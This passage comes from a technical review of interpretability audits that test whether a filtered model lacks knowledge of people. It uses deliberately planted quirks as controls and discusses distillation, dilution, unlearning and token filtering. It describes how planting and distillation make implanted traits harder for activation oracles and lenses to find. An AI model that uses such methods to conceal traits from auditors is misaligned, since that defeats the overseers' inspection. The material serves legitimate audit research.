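The built-in method is possible because OLMo's developers published all of its training data. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the preference stage of its post-training with the quirk present in less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs. The model then learned the quirk along with everything else, not in a separate burst at the end. (For Gemma, they added a similar preference stage of their own.)

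They adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the expression rates for each quirk were close, nearly all within 6 percentage points of the built-in version's. Including some repeats on reordered or regenerated data, this gave 61 models.

The next table covers two of the quirks in OLMo. The "lens" columns show how much probability the logit lens gives to words related to the quirk when applied to activation differences at the last layer. Szablewski and colleagues left out the submarine models trained on documents because another language model could often guess the quirk from those models' ordinary answers.

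| Planting method | Cakes: expression rate | Cakes: lens | Submarines: expression rate | Submarines: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into post-training | 30.6% | under 0.1% | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 29.7% | under 0.1% | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs, alone | 28.5% | under 0.1% | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 29.0% | under 0.1% | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, alone | 30.6% | under 0.1% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
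| Documents, mixed | 24.4% | 2.1% | – | – |
| Documents, alone | 23.4% | 2.4% | – | – |

For submarines, the reading was 20 times as high after demonstrations alone as after built-in training, although the built-in model expressed the quirk slightly more often. For cakes, the two models trained on documents had by far the highest readings at this layer and the lowest expression rates.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the quirk, the search tool and sometimes the base model. The most consistent result was that the built-in method had the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering on every quirk in both base models. The oracle led to the right quirk 10.8% of the time for models trained with the built-in method, against 41.1% for all trained models. With the logit lens, however, the built-in version of the Italian food quirk was relatively easy to read. Szablewski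 and colleagues expect that planting a quirk earlier in training would make it even harder to find, but they changed only this one stage.

At matched expression rates, models trained on submarine data that a language model wrote from scratch were consistently harder to read than models trained on submarine data adapted from existing conversations. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but it was tested only on the cake facts, which were hard to read anyway.

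### Distilled copies

Szablewski and colleagues then used the planted models as teachers, training clean student models on their answers to a set of prompts. They paired Gemma students with OLMo teachers and vice versa, because a student made from the same base model as its teacher can pick up traits that the training text doesn't visibly contain, as the cat model did.

Researchers trained 96 student models and matched each one's quirk expression rate to its teacher's. The activation oracle's accuracy was 16.3% on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% on models that had learned the quirk directly. Accuracy fell for every quirk in both base models, but the size of the drop depended on how the teacher had learned the quirk.

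| How the teacher learned the quirk | Oracle accuracy on its students |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Preference pairs, including the built-in version | 5.6% |

One possible explanation is that a search detects differences in style. Synthetic documents and demonstrations often differ from a model's normal way of writing, while a student trains only on its teacher's answers, which are mostly in the teacher's usual style.

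Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. The oracle did comparatively well on students whose teachers had been prompted to show the quirk rather than trained to. This comparison is confounded, because some of these students also showed the quirk in unrelated conversations or revealed it in ordinary answers.

Distillation takes little compute to produce hard cases for a positive control. Post-training with the quirk built in took about four hours on four high-end processors per model, while the shorter fine-tuning runs took about half an hour on one. With a mathematics-and-chemistry model, though, the student must also lack the excluded knowledge before it trains on the teacher's answers, so following Szablewski and colleagues' design would require a second restricted model with a different architecture.

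### When dilution helps

Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text reliably weakened the traces, but Szablewski and colleagues got inconsistent results with equal amounts of planted and unrelated material. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. Logit lens readings showed a moderate tendency to fall with mixing, although many were too close to noise to use. Among the distilled models, mixing lowered oracle accuracy by 17.4 points for students of demonstration-trained teachers and raised it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained teachers.

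Minder and colleagues held the number of planted documents constant, so a weaker trace could partly reflect weaker planting, particularly in Llama. Szablewski and colleagues instead held the expression rate constant, which sometimes meant training the mixed models on more of the planted material. For the cake facts in OLMo, the model with mixed preference pairs went through 13,504 examples, about half of them planted, while the unmixed one needed 2,688. The extra planted examples may have restored some of the trace that dilution removed.

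Minder and colleagues also read activations at the start of general text, whereas Szablewski and colleagues used chats. About 36% of the chat data that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in turned out to be duplicates, so it was less varied than they intended. None of these explanations has been tested separately.

Dilution still seems worth doing because it sometimes removes an unrealistic trace. But a diluted model isn't necessarily a hard case, so researchers have to check each one.

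### Damage from planting

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checks that cover more than whether the behaviour took. They compare each planted model with its original on five points:

- Behaviour: how often the model shows the planted behaviour when it should, and how often it does so when the trigger is missing.
- Knowledge: its accuracy on MMLU and, where relevant, on questions from its own field.
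- Chat quality: its score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another language model grades.
- Natural reasoning: how often another language model can tell its solutions to school mathematics problems from the original's. The ideal is 50%, which is chance.
- Natural activations: how many of the words that a Patchscope returns from the activation differences concern the planted subject. The ideal is none.

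All but the behaviour rate they convert to a scale on which 1 means indistinguishable from the original.

The checks were first applied to 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando* that had been trained on yes-or-no answers without explanations. These models kept 85.7% of the original model's chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining with preference pairs on the same decision rules repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to become more useful for working out the rule in the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most. Some of the lens's poor performance on *Pando* may therefore come from damage to the models rather than from the limits of the lens.

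Wang, Bau and Wallace found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues. The lens's success correlated with MMLU accuracy (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). One of the cake models was so degraded that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The lens returned fewer words about baking from this model than from a less degraded one that showed the planted behaviour equally often.

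Planting can therefore bias a detection rate in either direction, and the size of the bias depends on the readout. For example, the document-trained cake models still had obvious traces in their activation differences and scored only about 75–78% for natural activations. Any damage in such a model could make a search of the model's own activations look too weak, while the trace made a search of the differences look too strong.

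More damage does not always come with a lower detection rate, so researchers cannot treat the rate as a cautious estimate. For a third set of models, Wang, Bau and Wallace trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Among the models with the race bias, the Jacobian lens found more relevant words in those that kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with the gender bias, it found fewer in the ones that kept more of their chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). All these results are correlations, as Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge, so the damage may not have caused the differences in the readings.

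Their main remedy is to merge the planted model back towards the original by averaging the weights:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

The merged model is the planted model at $q = 1$ and the original at $q = 0$. For a LoRA correction, merging multiplies the scale $\alpha$ by $q$. In one medical model, the planted bias was about as strong at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, but it fell below the required level at $q = 0.6$. As $q$ fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's. Merged models had the best combined validation scores on all three biases.

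Wang, Bau and Wallace also recommend preference training over training directly on the desired answers. Preference training is suitable for planting a bias in a model that already knows some medicine, but not for planting a concept that is new to the model, such as false belief in a restricted model. For new concepts, merging a document-trained model looks more practical, provided the researchers measure the expression rate again afterwards.

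Their advice on mixing is the opposite of that of Minder and colleagues, who recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without undoing the planting. Adding chat data made the medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one dataset, the share of solutions in bullet points rose from 1.5% to 11.1%. Mixing brought no benefit in return, because their unmixed models had almost no trace for the extra data to remove.

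Researchers can follow both recommendations by testing for a trace first and diluting only if they find one. Diluting with a restricted model's own training text would probably not change the model's style much.

### Searches that need the original model

The 91% figure, like most of the stronger results from Szablewski and colleagues, depends on having the original model for comparison. Searching without the original is harder.

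| Search | With an original to compare | With one model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Logit or Jacobian lens | Reads the activation difference | Reads the model's own activations |
| Activation oracle | Describes the difference | Describes the model's own activations |
| SAE | Ranks features by how much they increased | Ranks features by how active they are |
| Steering with the average difference | Possible | Not possible |
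| Supervised probe | Compares scores before and after planting | Gives a score for the one model |

The submarine model with the highest lens reading scored 68.7% on activation differences but only about 0.001% on its own activations. Without an original model for comparison, none of the seven versions of the cake and Italian food quirks, or the five submarine versions in the main comparison, exceeded 0.1%. Similarly, an activation oracle's accuracy on the Italian food quirk varied greatly between planting methods when it described activation differences, but was roughly constant when it described the models' own activations. A ranking of planting methods based on one of these inputs therefore can't be used for the other.

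SAEs did little better. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, only one of 12 Gemma models gave a signal above the noise, even when compared with an original model. On military prompts, all five models with the submarine quirk did. But when Szablewski and colleagues ranked features by activity in one model alone, Gemma without the quirk also gave a signal above the noise, presumably because it already associates military subjects with submarines.

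A restricted model has an advantage here. If it lacks the concept of a false belief, an unplanted copy should respond to stories about false beliefs only through their wording or a general mechanism for out-of-date information. A response in the model's own activations would then be stronger evidence than it is in Gemma, which knew about submarines from the start. The published rates for searches on one model all come from general models, so they can't show how large that advantage is.

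Whether an auditor has a useful original depends on how the developer restricted the model:

- The developer trained it from scratch on filtered data. There is no earlier version with ordinary training to subtract. An ordinary model trained separately is no substitute, because the two networks won't generally use the same directions for the same things. Early checkpoints exist, but the difference from them covers almost everything the model has learned, including all its chemistry.
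- The developer removed knowledge from a general model. The general model is available, but the difference mainly reflects the removal. A trace of "people" could come from the training that suppressed the subject, and its absence wouldn't show that the suppression was complete.
- The developer fine-tuned a restricted model further. The version before fine-tuning is a good comparison for anything the extra training added, but not for what the model had already learned.

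For the mathematics-and-chemistry model trained from scratch, the auditor therefore has to rely on searches that work on one model. The positive control has to follow the same rule. Every planted copy has an unplanted twin, and it would be easy to let the searchers use it, but the resulting sensitivity would describe a search that nobody can run on the restricted model. (The searchers can still use thresholds from negative controls, since those apply equally to every model.)

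Even where a comparison is possible, the results can depend on the choice of baseline model. Szablewski and colleagues compared each planted model with its ancestor (the checkpoint before the relevant training) and with a sibling that had gone through similar training without the quirk. The oracles and steering often gave similar results with either baseline, but the logit lens results differed widely between the two.

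Researchers can still use the unplanted twins to check the planted copies before the search. They can run both on unrelated mathematics problems and apply a Patchscope to the average difference between their activations. If the Patchscope returns words about people, the planting has left a constant trace, and researchers should dilute the material, merge the model back or label the copy as an easy case.

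### Planting in several ways and reporting the range

The best current protection against an unrepresentative planting method is to use several methods. A control for the mathematics-and-chemistry model could plant knowledge of people through documents alone, documents mixed with the model's own training text, and demonstrations. It should also include harder cases: material scattered through a late stage of normal training, student models distilled from teachers with planted knowledge, and facts that always appear in the same wording, which Allen-Zhu and Li's probes could barely recover from a person's name.

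The researchers then match the expression rates. They can save each model at several points in training and choose versions whose rates on held-out questions are within a few percentage points of one another. Matching the number of documents wouldn't work, because in Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models, 960 documents planted the cake facts about as well as some 9,000 altered pairs among 378,000. To get a detection limit they can compare across methods, researchers should train to several expression rates and fit a curve for each method.

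Before the search, they also check every copy for damage. Accuracy on new mathematics and chemistry problems is a better test than MT-Bench, because the model isn't supposed to know about people. Another good test is whether a different language model can tell the planted copy's solutions from its twin's.

The results in the last table are invented. Each method has 20 copies with matched expression rates, and the search has a false-positive rate of 5%. The last column gives the probability that the restricted model has comparable knowledge if the search finds nothing, assuming a prior probability of 50%.

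| Planting method | Copies found | Sensitivity | Chance that the knowledge is there anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | 18 of 20 | 90% | 10% |
| Documents mixed with the model's own training text | 14 of 20 | 70% | 24% |
| Demonstrations | 12 of 20 | 60% | 30% |
| Scattered through late training | 8 of 20 | 40% | 39% |
| Distilled from planted teachers | 6 of 20 | 30% | 42% |

Pooling all 100 copies gives a sensitivity of 58% and a remaining chance of 31%, but these figures depend on how many copies the researchers trained by each method. With 60 copies trained on documents alone and ten by each other method, the expected sensitivity would be 74%, although the search would be no better.

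Sampling error doesn't explain the spread either. The exact 95% intervals, 68% to 99% for documents alone and 12% to 54% for the distilled copies, don't overlap. The researchers should therefore report each method's sensitivity with its own interval, and describe the whole search as finding between 30% and 90% of planted copies, depending on the planting method. Anyone claiming that the knowledge is absent should use the 30% figure, unless there is independent evidence that the restricted model would have acquired such knowledge in a form that is easier to detect.

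## What a planted control can show about a model said to lack social knowledge

Suppose an auditor's search finds 18 of 20 planted copies, rarely raises a false alarm, and finds nothing in the mathematics-and-chemistry model. The case for absence then has this form:

1. The search finds planted knowledge of people at a rate $s$.
2. If the restricted model had picked up such knowledge by itself, the search would find it at a similar rate.
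3. The search finds nothing in the restricted model.
4. The restricted model therefore probably lacks such knowledge.

The auditor measures how often the search finds planted knowledge and observes the empty result, but only assumes that natural knowledge is about as easy to find. A planted control can't test this assumption because it contains only planted knowledge. Yet updating the probability of hidden knowledge requires the search's sensitivity to natural knowledge. If that sensitivity is no higher than the false-positive rate, an empty result is no evidence of absence, however often the search finds planted knowledge.

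### How natural knowledge may differ

Fine-tuning usually plants knowledge in a concentrated burst at the end of training, on a subject the experimenter chose. A model could instead learn about people from scattered sentences in chemistry textbooks, at any point in training and on subjects nobody thought to plant.

How much a model retains depends on when the material appears in training and how much other text the model trains on. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained language models from scratch in pairs, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with extra passages, biographies and chats. In the 1-billion-parameter models, memory of extra material that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. Material that appeared only in the last quarter left a stronger memory than the same material spread throughout. The same number of copies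 left a weaker memory in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. A detection limit of 11,000 documents, measured by fine-tuning, may therefore correspond to far more than 11,000 documents scattered through pretraining.

Comparing models by expression rate instead of document count removes much of this difference. But natural knowledge may also take a different form in the activations. Szablewski and colleagues expect the effects of a quirk planted earlier in training to be more diffuse and more entangled with everything else the model learns, though they haven't tested this.

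Natural knowledge isn't always hard to find, though. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tested ten general models on Harry Potter, which the models knew from ordinary pretraining, and on a set of invented authors, about whom they got every question wrong. For each question $q_i$, they took a paraphrase $a_i$ without the identifying details and subtracted its activation:

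$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

These differences pointed in similar directions from one question to the next for Harry Potter, but scattered for the invented authors. The main measures of scatter separated the two subjects in all ten models. However, the models know Harry Potter very well, so this result doesn't show that the measures would detect a faint trace of knowledge. The two sets of questions also differ in more than whether the models know the answers, and those other differences could contribute to the separation.

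Concepts that nobody planted are a harder problem. Let $w_k$ be the probability that the model's natural knowledge, if it has any, takes form $k$, and let $s_k$ be the search's sensitivity to that form. Then

$$s_{\text{natural}} = \sum_k w_k s_k \;\ge \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{planted}} w_k s_k$$

Suppose the planted items cover forms with a total probability of 70%, and the search finds 90% of them. The control then guarantees a sensitivity of only 63%, because the search might find nothing at all in the remaining forms. Starting from a 50% chance that the knowledge is present, an empty result leaves 28% instead of the 10% that a sensitivity of 90% would give. (The false-positive rate here, and in the calculations below, is 5%.)

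A fixed checklist is likely to leave gaps of this kind. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, studied models after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge. Standard benchmarks showed little damage to other knowledge. They used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. The unlearned model gave useless answers to up to 98.7% of the resulting test questions, although the original model could answer them. Because the questions were selected to elicit bad answers, the figure shows that the gaps exist but not how common they are. An auditor could reverse the method and search for questions about people that a restricted model answers surprisingly well.

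### A test on natural behaviour

In August 2026, Adam Karvonen, who had also led the work on activation oracles, led a test of readouts on behaviour that nobody had planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and flags unexpected responses. An AI agent then edits the prompts to find out what causes those responses.

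In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of the correct 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, only one response contained the mistake.

These experiments provide the correct answers for a prediction test. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, gets the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. In some conditions it can also call a readout up to five times. The readout is an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE, each of which had helped in at least some earlier tests on fine-tuned models.

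None of the readouts helped. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, adding a readout changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the readout and its settings, and every 95% interval included zero. The result was the same for a second target model and with predictors from two other companies. Karvonen and colleagues also ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to optimise the prompts and settings for each readout, without any gain.

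Their explanation is that planted secrets stand out, because an investigator can find a secret word by looking for any concept in the readout that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the conversation, such as the names max and min. The readouts almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The autoencoder's output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

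CHIVE, however, tests the prediction of causes, while an auditor checking for absence wants to know whether a concept is present. A readout might reliably show that a model represents a character's embarrassment, yet not help predict whether the answer would change without it. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that developers often use readouts to make claims about what a model knew or believed, and that detecting such a state can be valuable in itself. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are also fairly simple, and nobody knows how well a perfect readout would do.

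The comparison with earlier tests is also confounded. Between the auditing games and CHIVE, the behaviour changed from planted to natural, and the task changed from naming a hidden quirk to predicting the effect of an edit. Either change could explain why the readouts stopped helping.

A restricted model resembles the planted case more than it resembles CHIVE in one respect. Suppose a chemist in a story drops a colleague's flask and leaves the room without speaking. If a readout returned "ashamed", the concept would stand out as a secret word does, because it appears nowhere in the text. CHIVE is therefore weak evidence that a search would miss such knowledge. It is better evidence against assuming that a success rate from planted models applies elsewhere.

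### What a hit and a miss are worth

Late, concentrated planting usually makes knowledge easier to find than scattered natural learning would. If so, the search's sensitivity to easy planted items is an upper limit on its sensitivity to natural knowledge:

$$s_{\text{natural}} \le s_{\text{easy}}$$

An upper limit on sensitivity is useful only when it is low. If the search finds 6 of 20 easy copies, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity has an upper end of 54%. Even if the sensitivity were that high, an empty result would lower a 50% chance of hidden knowledge only to 33%. No argument about the restricted model can make that result stronger evidence, unless the planted items turn out not to have been easy. If the search finds all 20, its sensitivity to natural knowledge could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

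Failing to detect easy planted knowledge discredits a probe, but only if the planting worked and didn't damage the model. Detecting it is weak evidence that the probe works, although it does rule out some basic faults, such as scrambled labels or a layer with nothing to read.

A miss may also mean that the test reads too little of the activations. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models in an experiment that left out one training example at a time, so they knew which example each retrained model lacked. An evaluator still missed many of the deletions. In one analysis, 7.8% of the examples became detectable only when the evaluator read more of the same models' activations than the 36 dimensions that the final classifier uses.

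Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that bears on searches for many concepts. Suppose an auditor computes $n$ linear scores from the same $d$ numbers. Each score should be at least $a$ when its own target is the one that applies, and no larger than $b$ in size when any other does. With $\rho = b/a$,

$$d \ge \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}$$

They derive this bound for deleted examples, but the algebra is the same for concepts. For 100 concepts and $\rho = 0.1$, $d$ has to be at least 51. A full activation vector has thousands of numbers, so it easily meets this requirement. An auditor who first compresses the vector to a few dozen numbers to save time could fall short of it, and a control with only five planted concepts wouldn't show the problem.

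### When hard controls make the estimate cautious

One reply is to plant items that are hard to find. If natural knowledge is easier to find than these items, then $s_{\text{natural}} \ge s_{\text{hard}}$, and the control gives a lower limit on $s_{\text{natural}}$, which is what a claim of absence needs. An auditor could then use the result from distilled copies, or from facts scattered thinly through late training, without knowing exactly what natural knowledge looks like.

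The planted control works only if the hard items are at least as hard for the chosen search to find as natural knowledge is. The ranking of planting methods by difficulty changes with the readout, so researchers have to establish the difficulty separately for each readout.

The hard items must also be the same kind of knowledge as the knowledge at issue. A set of facts that a search can barely find gives no lower limit for the concept of false belief or for the ability to track false beliefs. The planted knowledge must also appear about as often as the restricted model's own would. If the hard copies show the planted knowledge on 60% of relevant prompts and the restricted model would show its own on 5%, the restricted model's knowledge could be harder to find even if its form is easier to detect.

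Planting in a filtered model may also have unintended effects. As an extra safeguard, *Deep Ignorance* added documents with deliberately false biology to the last stage of training. The documents didn't reliably lower the models' scores on questions about biological threats, and often raised them. The researchers suspect that the biological-sounding text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions. A sham document about people, such as one about stairs in a railway station, could have a similar effect on a model trained on little text about people.

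The assumption that hard controls are harder than natural knowledge is testable, fortunately, but only on models whose natural knowledge is known.

### Models that never trained on a subject

Peleg and colleagues say that the ideal standard is a model trained from scratch without the subject, but that training one is too expensive. A few groups have nevertheless trained such models, leaving out biology or medicine but not knowledge of people.

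The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. The first keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which covers about 92% of the pretraining text. The second uses a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to keep, though the strictest version skips this stage and removes them all. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering, so every filtered model has an unfiltered counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training.

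Filtering out whole documents misses short passages on the unwanted topic in documents about something else, and models can learn from these. GPT-2, for instance, picked up basic French from snippets in English text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens to remove medical knowledge but keep biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used SAE features from another model to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels to mark medical tokens in the whole training set. In one version, the model processes the marked tokens but isn't trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaces them.

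With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that used about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The gap suggests that a sentence about what students tend to get wrong could matter for a mathematics-and-chemistry model, even in an otherwise impersonal textbook. Such sentences are also harder to mark than medical ones because they needn't contain any special vocabulary.

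Researchers test these models for missing knowledge in several ways:

- Multiple-choice questions. These are easy to game. In the four-option test used in *Deep Ignorance*, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.
- Scoring each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options. Here, the filtered models performed at chance.
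- Predicting text on the subject, and answering open questions about it.
- Attacks on the prompt or the activations that try to bring out hidden knowledge.
- Relearning. Researchers fine-tune the model on the missing subject and measure how quickly it catches up. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was there all along.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of such fine-tuning, on about 300 million tokens. In Rathi and Radford's comparison, the largest model that had undergone unlearning to remove medical knowledge caught up with 13 times fewer tokens than the one trained with placeholders. But relearning can be a poor measure of small differences. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia and compared a weak filter with a strict one. The two models took 325 and 350 steps, respectively, to relearn it.

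None of these tests replaces a search of the activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that after unlearning, a model can fail every multiple-choice question while a small decoder still recovers the answers from the model's activations. So if a developer restricted a general model by unlearning, its failure on such questions would be weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

Probing has the opposite weakness, because it can succeed when the model lacks the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fitted linear probes to their filtered models, the probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in the unfiltered model. They did much worse at separating text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had simply learned to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A probe that separates stories about people from laboratory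 reports could succeed in a restricted model for the same reason. Only success on finer distinctions, such as whether the technician expects ethanol or methanol, would be evidence of knowledge about minds.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports the same effect in image classifiers. A linear probe correctly identified 98.2% of the images in one class when applied to the original network, and 45.1% when applied to a network retrained from scratch without that class, presumably because features learned for other images were useful for these too. An auditor who expected a clean network to score at chance would have wrongly flagged the retrained network. The score of a network retrained this way is a much better threshold than chance.

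### Putting known amounts back

An unrestricted twin, trained on ordinary text, is a natural positive control. If a search can't find knowledge of false beliefs in the twin, which tracks them well in its answers, the search is useless. If it does find that knowledge, this shows only that the search can detect what a model learns from a very large amount of text, possibly billions of words about people.

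Developers could measure sensitivity to smaller amounts by training further twins from scratch with known shares of the social text put back, such as none, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The text would be real, and it would appear throughout training, as it would for the restricted model. Researchers could then plot detection against the share put back, check whether the hard planted copies are really harder than natural knowledge, and measure how relearning speed changes with that share.

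Tice and colleagues have come close to this for text about AI systems. Besides their filtered and unfiltered models, they trained one on filtered text plus synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. It behaved about as well as the model trained on unfiltered text plus the same stories. They measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether a probe would detect the difference, but others could run probes on models trained the same way.

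The obvious obstacle is compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end H100 processor, so training just one model at each of five doses would take about 100,000 hours. Adding the stories only in the last 10% of training still produced most of their behavioural benefit. Putting text back at that stage would take much less compute, but it would again test knowledge learned late in training. Smaller twins are another option, but Rathi and Radford found that filtering has a larger effect in larger models, so a detection limit from a small twin may not apply to a larger model.

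*Hubble* tests many items at several doses inside a single model. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each passage, biography or chat to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer dose levels for small collections. The items that appear zero times are negative controls in the same network. The insertions make up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, and the models' general abilities didn't suffer. Wei and colleagues also trained separate models on one type of material each, and the results matched those from the combined model, so the types seem to interfere very little with each other.

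The chats are especially relevant because they reveal a user's personality and interests only indirectly. The models did little better than chance when given a username and asked to pick that user's description from ten options. In the reverse test, the best model picked the right username from the description 34% of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times. An auditor who ran only the first test would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about these users. Wei and colleagues rightly conclude that such tests give only a lower limit on what a model has memorised.

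This design suits facts better than concepts or abilities. A model can know the birthplace of one invented person and not of another, so each biography can have its own dose. But a model that learns to track false beliefs from 64 stories may then do so for every story, including those with zero copies, so testing an ability like this requires a separate model for each dose. The *Hubble* models also trained on ordinary web text, so they already had the concepts that a restricted model should lack.

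| Control | Does the knowledge arrive naturally? | Is the dose known? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted copy | No | Yes | May be unusually easy or hard to search |
| Unrestricted twin | Yes | Only as "very large" | Reveals little about faint traces |
| Put-back twin | Yes | Yes | One pretraining run per dose |
| Random insertions in one model | Mostly | Yes, for each item | Suits separate facts, not general abilities |

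A developer who can't train a full set of put-back twins might train one or two at a low dose and use planted copies for the rest. The planted results become more believable if the search finds the natural knowledge in those twins about as often as it finds hard planted knowledge at the same expression rate.

### Discounting the sensitivity

Without such twins, the auditor has to guess how much lower the sensitivity is for natural knowledge. One way to see what is at stake is to multiply the measured sensitivity by a ratio $r$:

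$$s_{\text{natural}} = r \, s_{\text{planted}}$$

The only published figures of roughly the right kind are Szablewski and colleagues' rates for activation oracles, which named the quirk 16.3% of the time in distilled models and 41.1% in directly trained ones. Their ratio is about 0.40. Applied to a measured sensitivity of 90%, it gives 36%. With an even chance of hidden knowledge before the search, an empty result then leaves a chance of

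$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.643}{0.5 \times 0.643 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 40\%$$

instead of 10%. The discount is only an illustration. It comes from one readout, three harmless quirks and two small models, and distillation isn't the same as learning from chemistry textbooks. The true ratio could be much lower, or it could be above 1.

| Ratio $r$ | Sensitivity to natural knowledge | Chance left, starting from 50% | Chance left, starting from 20% |
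|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.40 | 36% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 45% | 17% |

An auditor can also start from a target chance and work out how sensitive the search must be. To lower a 50% chance to 20%, the search needs a sensitivity of 76% to natural knowledge. If it finds 90% of planted items, the ratio has to be at least 0.85, and the auditor can then check whether any evidence supports a ratio that high. With a ratio of 0.40, careful filtering would support the claim more than the search does. If filtering justified starting at 20% instead of 50%, an empty search would then lower the chance only to 14%.

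### Wording a claim of absence

A defensible claim specifies one kind of knowledge, an amount, a search and a condition. The example below uses invented numbers and concerns the ability to track other people's beliefs.

> We searched model M, which its developer trained from scratch on filtered mathematics and chemistry text, for the ability to track what another person believes. We do not count general mechanisms for tracking out-of-date information as this ability. With settings that we fixed beforehand, the search found nothing in M. In a blind test, it found the ability in 51 of 60 planted copies of the hardest type we tried (85%, 95% interval 73% to 93%) and raised a false alarm on 3 of 60 clean copies. The planted copies showed the ability on about 30% of relevant prompts. If M's own knowledge would be no harder to find than the planted knowledge, the chance that M has this much of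 the ability falls from 20% to about 7%, or from 50% to about 22%, using the lower end of the interval. We checked this condition on two put-back twins that showed the ability at a similar rate, and the search found it in both. We make no claim about smaller amounts, about other knowledge of people, or about what M could work out from its prompt or learn from further training.

The exclusion for prompts is necessary because filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it has just read. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models, when given a passage containing the answer, did well on the kind of biology questions they otherwise failed. A restricted model might similarly follow a story about false beliefs if the prompt first explained how such stories work.

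The developer would need separate statements for emotions, intentions and the model's knowledge of itself, each with its own planted copies. Each statement has to keep the word "if", because finding the ability in both twins is compatible with a sensitivity to natural knowledge as low as 16%.
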